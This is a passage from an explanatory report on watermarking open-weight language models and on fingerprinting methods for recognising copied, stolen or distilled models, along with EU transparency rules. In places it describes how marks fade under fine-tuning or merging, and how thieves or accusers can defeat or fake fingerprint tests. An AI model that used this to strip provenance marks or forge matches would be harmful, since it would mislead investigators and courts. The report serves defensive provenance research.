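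Even a perfect mark of this kind would identify only the model. If millions of people have downloaded the same file, a match on the threatening letter leads to a developer who doesn't know who sent it. The match is also poor evidence against the developer, because people who control a model can easily get it to write things its developer tried to prevent.

### How long the marks last

Most people who modify an open model are not trying to remove a watermark. They may quantise it (store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper computer), prune it (set some weights to zero), fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or merge it with another model (combine the weights of both). Gloaguen and colleagues tested how well watermarks survive these changes, using 100 passages of 200 tokens from Llama-2-7B for each setting. The table shows how many passages still had a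 detectable watermark with two of the watermarking methods, at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Change to the model | Trained-in favoured words | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantised to 4 bits per weight | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Half the weights pruned | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Merged equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 68% |
| Fine-tuned on web text, 500 steps | 35% | 48% |
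| Fine-tuned on web text, 2,500 steps | 22% | 29% |
| Fine-tuned on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55% | 66% |

The marks survive compression because compression is designed to preserve the model's behaviour, whereas fine-tuning is designed to change it. Merging the marked model with the unmarked original is a harsh test, since an attacker may not have the original if the developer releases only the marked version.

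A 5% false positive rate is also generous to the watermark, and far too high for accusing anyone.

Newer methods do better, but none solves the fine-tuning problem. *OpenMarkX* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on mathematics for 1,500 steps and detected its mark in 17% of texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with at most 8% for earlier methods. *OpenStamp* reports that its mark outlasts GaussMark's during fine-tuning, though all the marks it tested weakened. *MarkTune* (2025) improves GaussMark's balance between detectability and writing quality, and reports that its mark resists changes to the model.

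Shekhar and colleagues independently tested OpenStamp on two models. After moderate quantisation or pruning 30% of the weights, the detector still found 85.6% to 94.8% of marked texts. After 500 steps of a light form of fine-tuning, it found 28.8% for one model and 11.6% for the other. The passages were only 64 tokens long, and detection rates would probably have been higher with longer texts.

They also explain why some changes do more damage than others. The watermark raises the scores of some words and lowers others, and so does fine-tuning. To a first approximation, the average evidence per word changes by the covariance between the two sets of shifts:

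change in evidence ≈ Cov(watermark shift, fine-tuning shift)

If fine-tuning tends to lower the word probabilities that the watermark raised, the covariance is negative and the evidence shrinks. This formula closely matched the measured losses of evidence. An attempt to guarantee a maximum miss rate was less successful, because the guaranteed maximum was 100% in all eight cases.

Fine-tuning a model weakens its watermark most in the subject it is fine-tuned on. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% in that subject and to 28–40% elsewhere. A propagandist who fine-tuned a model on political columns would therefore remove most of the watermark from its political writing, perhaps without knowing it was there.

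Merging looks more manageable. More than 40,000 merged models are publicly available on Hugging Face, so Scharff and colleagues trained a model to keep its watermark after merging. At every training step, their software blends the current model with the unmarked original, checks how well the blend reproduces the watermark, and adjusts the current model so that the blend reproduces it better. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average.

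Developers might also do better by adding the mark from the start of training. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on about 9 billion tokens with the watermark present throughout. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector found 91% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate. When they instead used about 40 million tokens of training to add the mark to a finished model, the figure was 48%. With fine-tuning on general web text, the figures were closer, at 57% and 47%. Repeating this with a large model would be expensive, and nobody knows whether the advantage would hold.

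### How the Code changed course

The European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in December 2025, would have required signatories releasing open-weight models to "implement structural marking techniques encoded in the weights". A separate measure would have required companies that supply models to other businesses to ensure, before release, that the models' output could be marked. According to the draft's own glossary, the security of structural marking is "inherently limited" because the model has to contain the watermark key in some form.

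By March 2026 the requirement had gone. The European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that measures going beyond the AI Act had become voluntary. The final Code only encourages model developers to add watermarks. They can sign it voluntarily to show that their marks would satisfy the law when another company builds a product on the model.

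The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) calls this a significant change, but notes that the final wording fits the Act better because Article 50 imposes duties on AI systems, not models. That is a strong legal objection to the first draft, since a code that helps companies comply with a law is a strange place to add a duty the law doesn't contain.

WITNESS's *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* urged the drafters to restore the measure, which it considered within the law's scope. Its main argument is about who escapes. Commercial services would mark their output, but individuals using open weights informally would have no obligation at any stage, and WITNESS believes that this is where determined spreaders of disinformation work. It proposed dividing the job:

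- Developers would mark a model during training.
- People who fine-tune it would preserve the mark where technically feasible.
- Hosting sites would make sure the models they distribute kept a mark or gained one.

WITNESS accepted that current marks don't fully withstand heavy fine-tuning or merging, but replied that "Imperfect friction is still friction". The durability results partly support this. Someone who downloads a marked model and runs it unchanged, or compressed to fit a home computer, would produce marked text. The argument is weaker for determined offenders, who can choose an unmarked model. Many such models are already on people's computers, and no new rule can recall them.

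The second part of the proposal would also burden small developers. Ordinary fine-tuning wears away the watermark, so a developer would have to train it in again to preserve it, and might need the key to do so. A company that shared its key with thousands of strangers would make forgery much easier.

### Which duties remain

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from most of the law, but not from Article 50. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model or a software library as a component, which Article 50 does not cover until someone builds it into a complete system.

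Suppose a laboratory publishes the weights of an image model, and a start-up turns them into a free app for European users. The start-up, not the laboratory, has to make sure the app marks its pictures, even if the start-up publishes all its code. If the laboratory also released its own finished app, it would have to mark that app's output.

The exemption for private users, such as the former partner in the earlier example, does not cover any activity that regularly brings someone an economic benefit, which the guidelines treat as professional. A man who makes one fake image of an acquaintance at home is a private user, but he would not be if he sold such images every week.

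Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk already have to reduce that risk under Article 55, and the European Commission's guidelines say marking at the model level may be part of how they do so. This could give regulators a legal basis for asking the largest developers about marks in their weights, though it falls well short of a general requirement.

### How much misuse runs on open models

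The case for marking open weights depends partly on how much harmful content people make with them, and WITNESS gives no figures. The best-known cases in this report involved hosted services rather than open weights. The people behind Ervin Hoskins used ChatGPT, and the users who digitally undressed women on X used Grok. But public cases probably overstate the role of hosted services, because OpenAI can investigate and announce misuse of ChatGPT but can't see what people do with a model on their own computers.

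There is better evidence about fake images of real people. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 downloadable models adapted to depict particular individuals, mostly on the site Civitai. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022, and 96% of the models depicted women. The download count doesn't show how many images people made, and some of the images were presumably harmless. Still, the numbers are large enough that a scheme covering only hosted services would miss a substantial part of the problem.

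These users work with fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning could damage a mark spread through the weights. A mark in an image generator's decoder might survive better, because people who adapt a generator to depict a particular person usually change other parts of it. Testing this on the models people download would be more useful than another experiment on Llama-2-7B.

#### An illustration of coverage

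The following figures are invented to show how losses add up, and are not estimates. Suppose that 60% of harmful items come from services that mark their output, that half of those items keep their mark, and that detectors find 90% of the marks that remain. Investigators could then trace

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 27%

of harmful items to a provider. A perfect detector would raise this only to 30%. If every mark survived, it would be 54%. But if offenders moved to open models and the share from marked services fell to 30%, investigators could trace only 13.5%.

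Now suppose the other 40% of items all come from open models, and that marks in the weights survive in a quarter of them. With the same detector, investigators could link another 9% of harmful items to a particular model. That would help a platform label content or measure how much of it comes from AI. But none of those items would lead to a customer account, so the woman trying to find out who made a fake image of her would be little better off.

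### Hosting sites, licences and app stores

Hosting sites are a more promising place to intervene because many people get their models there. A site can remove a model that someone advertises for undressing people, and it usually has an account for the uploader. In May 2025 Civitai banned models made to depict real people, after pressure from payment companies. Such a ban doesn't affect copies that people already have, and uploaders can move to a less careful site, but it makes the models harder for casual users to find.

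A hosting site could also check whether an uploaded model still carries a mark, which is much easier than checking a single letter because the site can generate many passages to test. Suppose the detector has a false positive rate of 5%, and fine-tuning has weakened the mark until the detector finds it in only 22% of passages. In 500 passages, an unmarked model would produce about 25 matches by chance, while the fine-tuned model would produce about 110, far too many to be a coincidence. The site could therefore recognise the model even though an investigator with one passage probably could not.

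Licences are weaker, because a developer can forbid users to remove a mark but can enforce the ban only against someone it has identified. Such a ban also conflicts with the idea of a free licence, which lets people modify the model as they like. For metadata marks, the Code avoids this conflict by asking developers of openly licensed models only to tell users that they shouldn't remove the marks. A licence is still useful against businesses, which can be identified and usually want to stay within the law.

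App stores and payment companies can limit misuse by people who would never install a model themselves. The EU's ban on undressing tools gives these companies a clear reason to refuse such apps, whether or not the model behind an app is open. But they have no control over someone who runs a model at home and pays nobody.

### When a requirement would be worth it

The most important missing fact is which models offenders use and how they have modified them. Police who seize a computer in a case about fake intimate images could record whether the suspect used a hosted service, an unchanged open model or a modified one. If most suspects ran unchanged or compressed models, marks in the weights would help catch many of them, but if most used fine-tuned models, requiring such marks would achieve little until they could better survive fine-tuning.

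Regulators would also need tests on current models, run by people who didn't design the watermarks. The testers could take the most popular modified versions of a marked model, check whether the watermark is still detectable in text and images from each at a false positive rate far below 5%, and compare the marked model's general performance with that of the unmarked original. They should also watch whether users abandon marked models for unmarked ones, since a requirement that only moved people to developers it didn't cover would reduce the share of content anyone could recognise.

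On present evidence, it would be reasonable to ask the largest developers to mark new open models in a way that survives compression, and to publish how long the marks last after other changes. That would help with labelling and measurement while placing a fairly small burden on everyone else. The same rule would be much harder to defend as a way of finding offenders, because even a permanent mark would identify only the file they downloaded.

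## How a copied or stolen model is recognised

For a developer who thinks someone has copied its model, identifying the model is the whole task.

Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 on two clusters of 24,000 specialised processors each, but anyone who has the finished weights can adapt them for a tiny fraction of that cost. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a start-up that downloads a licensed model, fine-tunes it and claims to have trained it from scratch. If the start-up sells access through an online service, its customers never see the weights. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes a thief with the same plan, who expects a little fine-tuning to change the weights enough to hide the copying.

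A thief can easily rename a stolen model and hide its weights, but Nikolić and colleagues point out that changing the model enough to disguise its behaviour would cost nearly as much as training a new one. Stealing it would then have saved the thief little, so most copies should keep traces of their origin.

### Four kinds of copy

An exact copy has the same weights as the original under a different name. If the owner can get hold of the file, a simple comparison will identify it. Recognising the copy is difficult only when it runs behind a service that doesn't give access to the weights.

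Fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, but the copy starts from the original's weights and usually stays close to them. A merged model may average its parents' weights or take whole layers from them, so one layer may match a parent perfectly while the rest does not.

A distilled model learns only from the original's answers, so it may pick up the original's phrasing, mistakes and watermark without sharing any of its weights. Shi and colleagues treat distillation as a way to reproduce a model's commercial value without paying to develop the model.

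Each test for copying is meant to rule out an innocent explanation, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability, if that explanation is true, of getting a result at least as strong as the one found. Different tests rule out different innocent explanations, so equally small p-values from two tests can mean different things.

### Secret prompts with fixed replies

Before releasing a model, its owner can train it to give specific replies to a few secret prompts. If a suspect model later gives the same replies to those prompts, it is probably derived from the owner's model.

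*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method in which the owner trains a model to answer ten secret prompts with the Japanese word for hedgehog. Each prompt is a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random pieces of vocabulary, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The training set also contains five ordinary instructions for every secret prompt, to stop the model from answering normal questions with nonsense. Fingerprinting a model with 13 billion parameters took less than a minute on one processor.

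The researchers marked 11 models and fine-tuned them on ordinary data to make 51 copies. With the most reliable version of the method, every copy gave all ten replies, but the owner needs the suspect model's weights to use it. With queries alone, copies of ten of the models gave only 32% to 44% of the replies on average. Phrasing the prompts as a conversation and training the model only on the reply worked much better. In a further test, 11 of 12 copies gave every reply, and the other gave 75%.

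Someone running a stolen model could easily block prompts that look like gibberish. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses prompts that resemble ordinary ones, with replies that are sensible but uncommon. Suppose the prompt is "A good pet for a small flat is a", and the model gives "cat" a probability of 55% and "hamster" 25%. The software sets aside these two words, which together make up 80%, picks at random from the next three most likely, perhaps "rabbit", "budgie" and "tortoise", and trains the model to give that reply.

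Because the replies are plausible, the model has to change less to learn them. The researchers planted 24,576 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. After they fine-tuned the model on a standard set of instructions, 77% of the prompts still worked when they had planted 1,024, and more than 60% still worked when they had planted 8,192.

A large supply of prompts is useful because testing a suspect may reveal them, and the suspect's operator can then block them. It also lets the owner give each recipient a differently marked copy. Suppose 2,048 recipients share a pool of 2,048 prompts, and each copy has a 24.3% chance of including each prompt, so every copy contains about 500. Each time a suspect service replies correctly to a prompt, every recipient whose copy contains that prompt scores a point. If the service runs one of these copies unchanged, that copy's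 recipient will score about 500, while the others will score about 120 because their selections partly overlap. A developer in Mistral's position could use this method to learn which partner's copy had leaked.

### How surprising are five matches?

Suppose an owner plants 20 secret prompts, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving the right reply to each. On average it would match 0.2 of them. The probability of five or more matches is

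P(X ≥ 5) = Σ C(20, i) × 0.01ⁱ × 0.99²⁰⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.0000014

where i runs from 5 to 20 and C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts from 20. That is roughly one in a million, or more exactly one in 730,000. Fine-tuning could destroy 15 of the 20 prompts and the owner would still have strong evidence.

This figure assumes that the matches are independent, so that one lucky match doesn't make another more likely. The ten prompts in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* all have the same reply, "hedgehog", so a single quirk in an unrelated model could produce many matches at once. Such a quirk is unlikely, but the formula doesn't account for it. If one unrelated model in 1,000 tended to give the shared reply to half of all strange prompts, the average chance of a match would barely rise, from 1% to about 1.05%. But such a model would score five or more matches 99% of the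 time, raising the risk of a false match from one in 730,000 to about one in 1,000.

Nasery and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing each reply separately at random. An unrelated model's answers don't depend on those draws, so its matches are independent of one another even if its answers follow unusual patterns.

The 1% chance needs support too. In the paper's experiment, the unmarked model gave the chosen replies an average probability of 1.4%, which would raise the chance of five or more matches out of 20 to about seven in a million. An unrelated model might give them a higher probability. With three possible replies, the random draw guarantees only that the match rate is at most one in three. At that rate, five or more matches would happen 85% of the time, and the owner would need 18 to bring the chance of a false match below one in a million.

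More prompts solve this. If the owner plants M prompts, chooses each reply from k possibilities and requires m matches, the false positive rate is at most

exp(−2(m − M/k)² / M)

With 100 prompts and three possible replies, 60 matches bring the risk of a false identification below one in a million. If 77% of the prompts survive fine-tuning, the owner can expect about 77 matches, so the test works even on the most cautious assumption.

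### Comparing the weights

An owner who planted no identifying mark in a model can still compare its weights with those of a suspected copy, if the copy's weights are available. However, the distance between the weights can be misleading. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* reports an average distance of 189 between Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model derived from it, and only 145 between Llama 2 and Amber, which has the same design but no connection with Llama 2.

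*HuRef* compares models by the direction of their weights instead of the distance between them. All the weights in a model, written as one long list of numbers, define a direction in a space with billions of dimensions. Once the main training has settled, later training hardly changes this direction, even when it includes large amounts of new text or human feedback.

Interpreting a similarity score still requires knowing how similar two unrelated models would be by chance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) derives this benchmark from the way training starts. Software first fills the model with random numbers. Each layer has thousands of internal units, which come to respond to different patterns during training. Their order is arbitrary, and reordering them together with their connections would not change the model's answers.

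In a fine-tuned copy, the 57th unit should still resemble the 57th unit of the original because one grew out of the other. In a model that started from different random numbers, the most similar unit could be anywhere. The test uses this difference as follows:

1. For each layer, the software pairs the units of the two models so that the paired units are as similar as possible overall.
2. It compares the position of each unit with the position of its partner. If d is the difference between the two positions and h is the number of units, the rank correlation is r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)).
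3. It calculates how often a random pairing would give a correlation this high, and combines the results from all layers into one p-value.

If every unit pairs with the one in the same position, r is 1. With only ten units, a random pairing would produce this match once in about 3.6 million tries, and real layers have thousands of units.

The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁷. These included pairs containing Llemma, even though its developers had trained it on 750 billion additional tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

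The false positive rate equals the threshold the tester chooses, provided that the training process treats all units alike. The proof holds however the suspect model was trained, so the owner doesn't have to trust the other side. The same test showed that Mistral's leaked model is not independent of Meta's Llama 2 70B. Mistral had therefore built on a model that Meta had released for others to use under licence.

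This version requires two models with the same design, and a thief could defeat it by shuffling the units. A second version works whatever order the units are in. Each unit in these models receives two sets of signals, and any reordering has to move both together. The software matches the units of one model to those of the other, once using each set, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It can also compare individual layers, and so find which parts of a merged or shortened model came from another. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1-8B that Meta had used to build the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

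The second version has no mathematical guarantee, but its scores for 141 unrelated pairs were spread out as p-values should be. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights. At four stages of training, the test gave values of 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. The last would count as a match at a 5% threshold, but a tester can use a far stricter threshold because every related pair scored almost zero.

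### Comparing what happens inside

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, compare the numbers a model produces internally while it reads. Both models read the same 200 statements. For each model, the software builds a table showing how similar its internal response to each statement is to its response to every other statement. It then measures how closely the two tables agree:

similarity = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

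Here X and Y are the two models' responses, and HSIC measures how strongly their tables vary together. The comparison uses only the relationships between statements, so the two models' layers can differ in size. Models derived from Llama-2-7B had an average similarity of 0.96 to it, compared with 0.24 for unrelated models such as Qwen and Mistral.

The unrelated models in that comparison came from other families, so the gap does not show how well REEF separates close relatives. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) repeated the test on 22 suspects and included close relatives of the true parent among the candidates. REEF ranked the true parent first for 15 suspects and in the top three for 21. REEF is therefore good at recognising a family but less reliable at identifying the exact parent, which could matter if a developer released two versions under different licences.

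Other internal traces might help. According to Xu and colleagues, the spread of values in the weights that control a model's attention (how it relates the words in a text to one another) changes very little during training. The suspicion that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derives from a Qwen model is based on this kind of pattern. Xu and colleagues also describe a method that compares how models respond internally to harmful and harmless requests. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) looks for outputs that a model favours because of its random starting weights. If the outputs that two models favour most overlap more than chance would explain, the models may have started from the same random weights. This could reveal a copy made early in training, before the model had learned much.

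### Questioning the suspect

Someone who sells access to a stolen model is unlikely to hand over its weights, but the test designed by Nikolić and colleagues needs only the model's answers. It sends the same short, random prompts to the suspected copy, the model it is claimed to derive from, and several unrelated models as controls, and records the first token of each answer. It then calculates the share of prompts on which two models give the same first token.

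Suppose the suspect agrees with the claimed parent on 400 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 300. If the true rates were equal, this difference would be 4.7 standard errors from zero, so chance is a poor explanation. The software repeats the comparison for every control and adjusts its threshold for how many it makes. It reports a match only if the suspect agrees significantly more with the claimed parent than with every control.

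The null hypothesis for each comparison is that the suspect agrees no more with the claimed parent than with that control. Rejecting it doesn't prove copying, since two medical models may give similar answers because both learned medicine. The researchers chose a 5% error rate, which covers chance differences in agreement but not wrong conclusions about where a model came from.

They tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts, it recognised 89% of derived models in one collection and 82% in the other. Between 5% and 10% of its matches were wrong. This differs from its false positive rate, which is the share of unrelated models that it wrongly matches.

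In the larger collection, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased the share of copies found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of matches that were correct from 95% to 92%. The extra prompts made the test sensitive to weak similarities, some of which had nothing to do with copying.

The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four controls chosen at random, 55% of matches were correct in one collection and fewer than 10% in the other, which contained many specialised models. An owner should therefore include controls that do the same job as the suspect. Naming the parent in advance, as an owner with a definite suspicion would, also helps. Nearly all matches were then correct, partly because a mistaken match counted only if it pointed to the named model.

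A model's behaviour can mislead about its origin. Zhu and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to possible next words, and found that CodeLlama differed more from its parent, Llama 2, than two independently trained models did.

*RAFP* (2025) also makes a copy easier to recognise, by using prompts that the original model would rarely encounter. Fine-tuning mostly changes how a model answers the kinds of questions in its new training data, so its replies to rare prompts should change little. For models with several possible parents, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of candidates designed to include all the true parents with a chosen level of confidence. This suits merged models better than a test that returns only one parent.

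### The order of the training data

An owner can avoid the problem of choosing controls by testing for the order of its training examples. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so nobody else's training would reproduce that order, and a model tends to retain later examples slightly better than earlier ones. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, look for traces of the order in a suspect model. The title refers to a palimpsest, a parchment on which earlier writing remains faintly visible beneath later writing.

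The owner runs a sample of the original training texts through the suspect model and records the probability it assigns to each one. The test statistic is the rank correlation between those probabilities and the order in which the owner's model was trained on the texts. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the owner's training run. An independent model may have been trained on the same texts, but it would not systematically assign higher probabilities to those that came late in the owner's order, because that order was random. The tester therefore sets the false positive rate by choosing the significance threshold, whatever the texts contain.

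The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. With n texts, a correlation of ρ is about ρ√n standard deviations from zero. A correlation of 0.01 is one standard deviation from zero with 10,000 texts, which could easily be chance, but ten with a million. Subtracting the probabilities that an unrelated model assigns to the same texts removes much of the noise and reduces the number of texts needed about tenfold.

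Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models derived from the Pythia and OLMo families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, including some made by averaging several fine-tuned versions. The p-value was about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. The four Pythia models with weaker results were all among the smallest tested, and fine-tuning had badly damaged three of them. The test also revealed an unexpected mistake in the training of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a popular research model. It was supposed to have been trained on data with the duplicates removed, but what it had memorised matched the order of the version that still contained them, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

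The main drawback is that the owner must have kept a record of the training order, and an outside expert would need to see at least part of it to check the result. The researchers suggest disclosing only the order of material such as Wikipedia articles. Many services also return words without their probabilities, but the researchers found that they could estimate these well enough from the answers.

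A related test needs only text that someone has already published. The owner repeats the last part of the original training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median p-value was 0.0014, but in a quarter of trials it was above 0.06. The test could provide a lead about a social media account. A version that avoids this retraining looks in the text for phrases from the training data, but it needed more than a million tokens before its median p-value fell below 0.05. This version would be better suited to estimating how much of a platform's text comes from one model.

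### Models trained on marked output

Distillation is the hardest kind of copying to recognise from weights. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent of its teacher because it starts from its own random weights. A prompt planted in the teacher is unlikely to help either, since the new model learns only from the teacher's answers to other questions.

If the teacher watermarks its answers, however, the new model may learn the watermark. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues called this effect radioactivity in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). To test for it, the owner generates a large amount of text with the suspect model and runs the ordinary watermark detector on it. With the favoured-word scheme, the detector again compares the number of favoured words with the number expected by chance. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model's word choices are unrelated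 to the owner's key.

The inherited preference may be very faint, but the owner can make it easier to detect by collecting more text. Suppose 50% of words would be favoured by chance, and the suspect model has learned to use favoured words 51% of the time. The difference is 0.6 standard deviations in 1,000 words but 6.3 in 100,000, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tests. The tester must count each repeated combination of words only once and keep marked text out of the prompts, because the model might copy it.

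Gloaguen and colleagues trained a watermark into a model, and the detector found it in 99% of passages before anyone changed the model. This suggests how strongly a model can inherit a watermark. But they deliberately taught the model the mark and gave it the probabilities behind every word. Someone distilling a commercial service usually sees only the finished text and may mix it with other data, so the mark would probably be weaker. A scheme like SynthID-Text, whose pattern depends on the previous four tokens, should also be harder to inherit than one that depends on a single token, because the student model sees each combination less often.

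A positive result would show that the suspect model was trained on marked text, but not how its developer got that text. Now that Anthropic and OpenAI mark some of their output, a developer who collects ordinary web pages may gather watermarked text without using either company's services.

### Choosing a test

| Test | What the tester needs | Null hypothesis | Measured success | False positives |
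|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted prompts with separately drawn replies | Prompts planted before release, then queries | The suspect does not come from the marked model | 77% of 1,024 prompts survived fine-tuning | Limited by a formula if the draws stay secret |
| Pairing of internal units | Both models' weights | The models had independent random starting weights | All 69 related pairs among 21 models | Equal to the chosen threshold for models with the same design |
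| REEF | Both models' internal responses | None, since it gives a similarity score | True parent ranked first for 15 of 22 suspects | No fixed rate |
| Agreement on next tokens | Queries and suitable controls | The suspect agrees no more with the parent than with the controls | 82–89% of derived models | 5–10% of matches were wrong |
| Training order | The training record and the suspect's word probabilities | The suspect is independent of the owner's training run | p-value of about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six of more than 40 models | Equal to the chosen threshold |
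| Inherited watermark | The watermark key and a large amount of the suspect's text | The suspect's word choices are unrelated to the key | 99% of passages after deliberate training | Equal to the chosen threshold if the tester removes repeats |

For a suspect whose weights are public, pairing the internal units is the best choice because it found every copy and has a proven error rate. For a chatbot behind a service, planted prompts take few resources and are easy to explain, but the owner must have planted them before the model was copied or stolen. Otherwise, the owner can use the training order or compare the suspect's answers with those of well-chosen controls. An inherited watermark is the most direct evidence of distillation, but only if the service was watermarking its output at the time.

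Most of these experiments used much smaller models than a company would go to court over. Nikolić and colleagues tested models of up to 4 billion parameters and Kuditipudi and colleagues up to 12 billion, though Zhu and colleagues included a few with 70 billion. A large developer could check its chosen test in advance by mixing fine-tuned, merged and distilled versions of its own models, whose history it knows, with unrelated models and asking an outside tester to identify the related ones.

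## Does a fingerprint match prove theft?

A fingerprint match gives a developer good evidence that two models are related. To support an accusation of theft, the developer must also show that the accused copied its model and that the copying was unlawful.

### From a match to an accusation

Two models can be related without either being stolen, since both may derive from a third model that anyone is free to use. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) count two models as related even if they share only the random numbers from which their training began. Many similarity scores are also the same whichever model the tester puts first, so they cannot show which model is the original.

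| What the owner claims | What a match contributes | What else the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| The models are related | Strong evidence, if the test has a known error rate | Results for unrelated models of the same kind |
| The suspect copied the owner's model | A link between the two models | Dated copies of the owner's model, training records and evidence that the suspect had access |
| The copying was unlawful | Nothing by itself | Licence terms, a contract or evidence of a break-in |

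Suppose a developer lends its model to a partner for research, and a chatbot whose fingerprint matches the model's appears a year later. The match gives the developer a reason to investigate. The developer could have a case if an access log shows that the partner downloaded the model and their contract forbids commercial use. If the contract allows commercial use, the developer would have no case even with a strong match.

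### When the copier changes the model

*SoK: Large Language Model Copyright Auditing via Fingerprinting* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LeaFBench, a benchmark for checking whether fingerprints survive the changes that people make to models. It contains 149 models based on seven originals and covers 13 kinds of change, including fine-tuning, compression and merging. Zhang and Goldstein used it to compare their own test, MDIR, with four others that need access to the suspect model's weights. The table shows the share of derived models that each test detected at a false positive rate of 1%.

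| Test | What it compares | Derived models found |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How the weights would have to move to fit a text better | 37.4% |
| REEF | Internal responses to the same statements | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Features of the weights that training barely changes | 94.3% |
| Parameter distribution | How widely the attention weights vary in each layer | 99.2% |
| MDIR | Matching patterns in the weights themselves | 100% |

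These scores probably overstate how well the last three tests work. Some of the 13 changes, such as giving a chatbot new standing instructions, don't alter the weights, so a test that reads only the weights can't fail on them. The models are also small, with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025).

A fingerprint test's success rate depends heavily on how closely the candidate models are related. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that REEF identified the correct base model for all 48 altered models tested, which came from six families. REEF was much less reliable in the trial described earlier, where the candidates included close relatives of the true parent. An owner who quoted the perfect score in a dispute over two similar models would mislead the court.

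Heavy fine-tuning also interferes with fingerprinting more than LeaFBench suggests. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that similarity scores from two weight-based measures, one of them from HuRef, fell clearly for some fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B.

Results for planted prompts vary even more. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its marked models kept their fingerprints almost perfectly after fine-tuning on two datasets. But when *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* tested two older planting methods on its 48 altered models, the secret replies appeared only 52.1% and 58.3% of the time. Merging with another model is even harder for most planted fingerprints to survive. *FPEdit* (2025) found that they tend to fade as the unmarked model's share of the mixture grows, although one method kept all of its fingerprints at every ratio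 tested.

A failed test is therefore weak evidence of innocence, especially if the owner could only send the suspect questions.

### How an owner could make a false claim

An owner can also fake a match. Suppose a company sends a rival's chatbot 100,000 odd questions, and each has a 1% chance of producing a chosen reply. About 1,000 will do so by chance. The company could then claim that 20 of these were secret prompts it had planted years earlier, and the rival would appear to match all 20.

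A dated commitment prevents the owner from choosing the secret prompts after seeing the rival's model. Before releasing its own model, the owner computes a hash of the model file, the prompts and the expected replies, and gives the hash to a third party that records the date. Nobody can learn the prompts from the hash. In a later dispute, the owner discloses the prompts, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the list has not changed.

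The registration date doesn't prove that the questions are fair. An owner could register questions that most models would answer in the same way, then accuse whoever releases a model next. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed with image classifiers that claims prepared in advance could succeed against independent models, including a commercial Amazon service. *FIT-Print* (2025) found the same weakness in other fingerprinting methods and proposed one designed to resist it.

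Besides recording the date, a register could choose the expected replies, drawing each at random from several plausible ones after the owner has submitted the prompts. The owner would then train the model to give those replies. The formula given earlier for separately drawn replies would put an upper limit on the risk of a false match. The register could also test the prompts on models the owner had never seen, and reject the list if their replies matched the expected ones.

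Tests that need no planted prompts can also produce false matches. *SELF* (2025) compared Llama-2-7B with seven unrelated models and found that REEF could wrongly report a match, depending on which texts the tester used. It also found that someone who controls the inputs to a HuRef comparison can make unrelated models look alike. A neutral tester should therefore choose the inputs, or both sides should agree on them before anyone sees the results.

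Fingerprints can also help the accused. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* includes experiments on claims of non-infringement, in which a developer tries to show that its model does not derive from the accuser's.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

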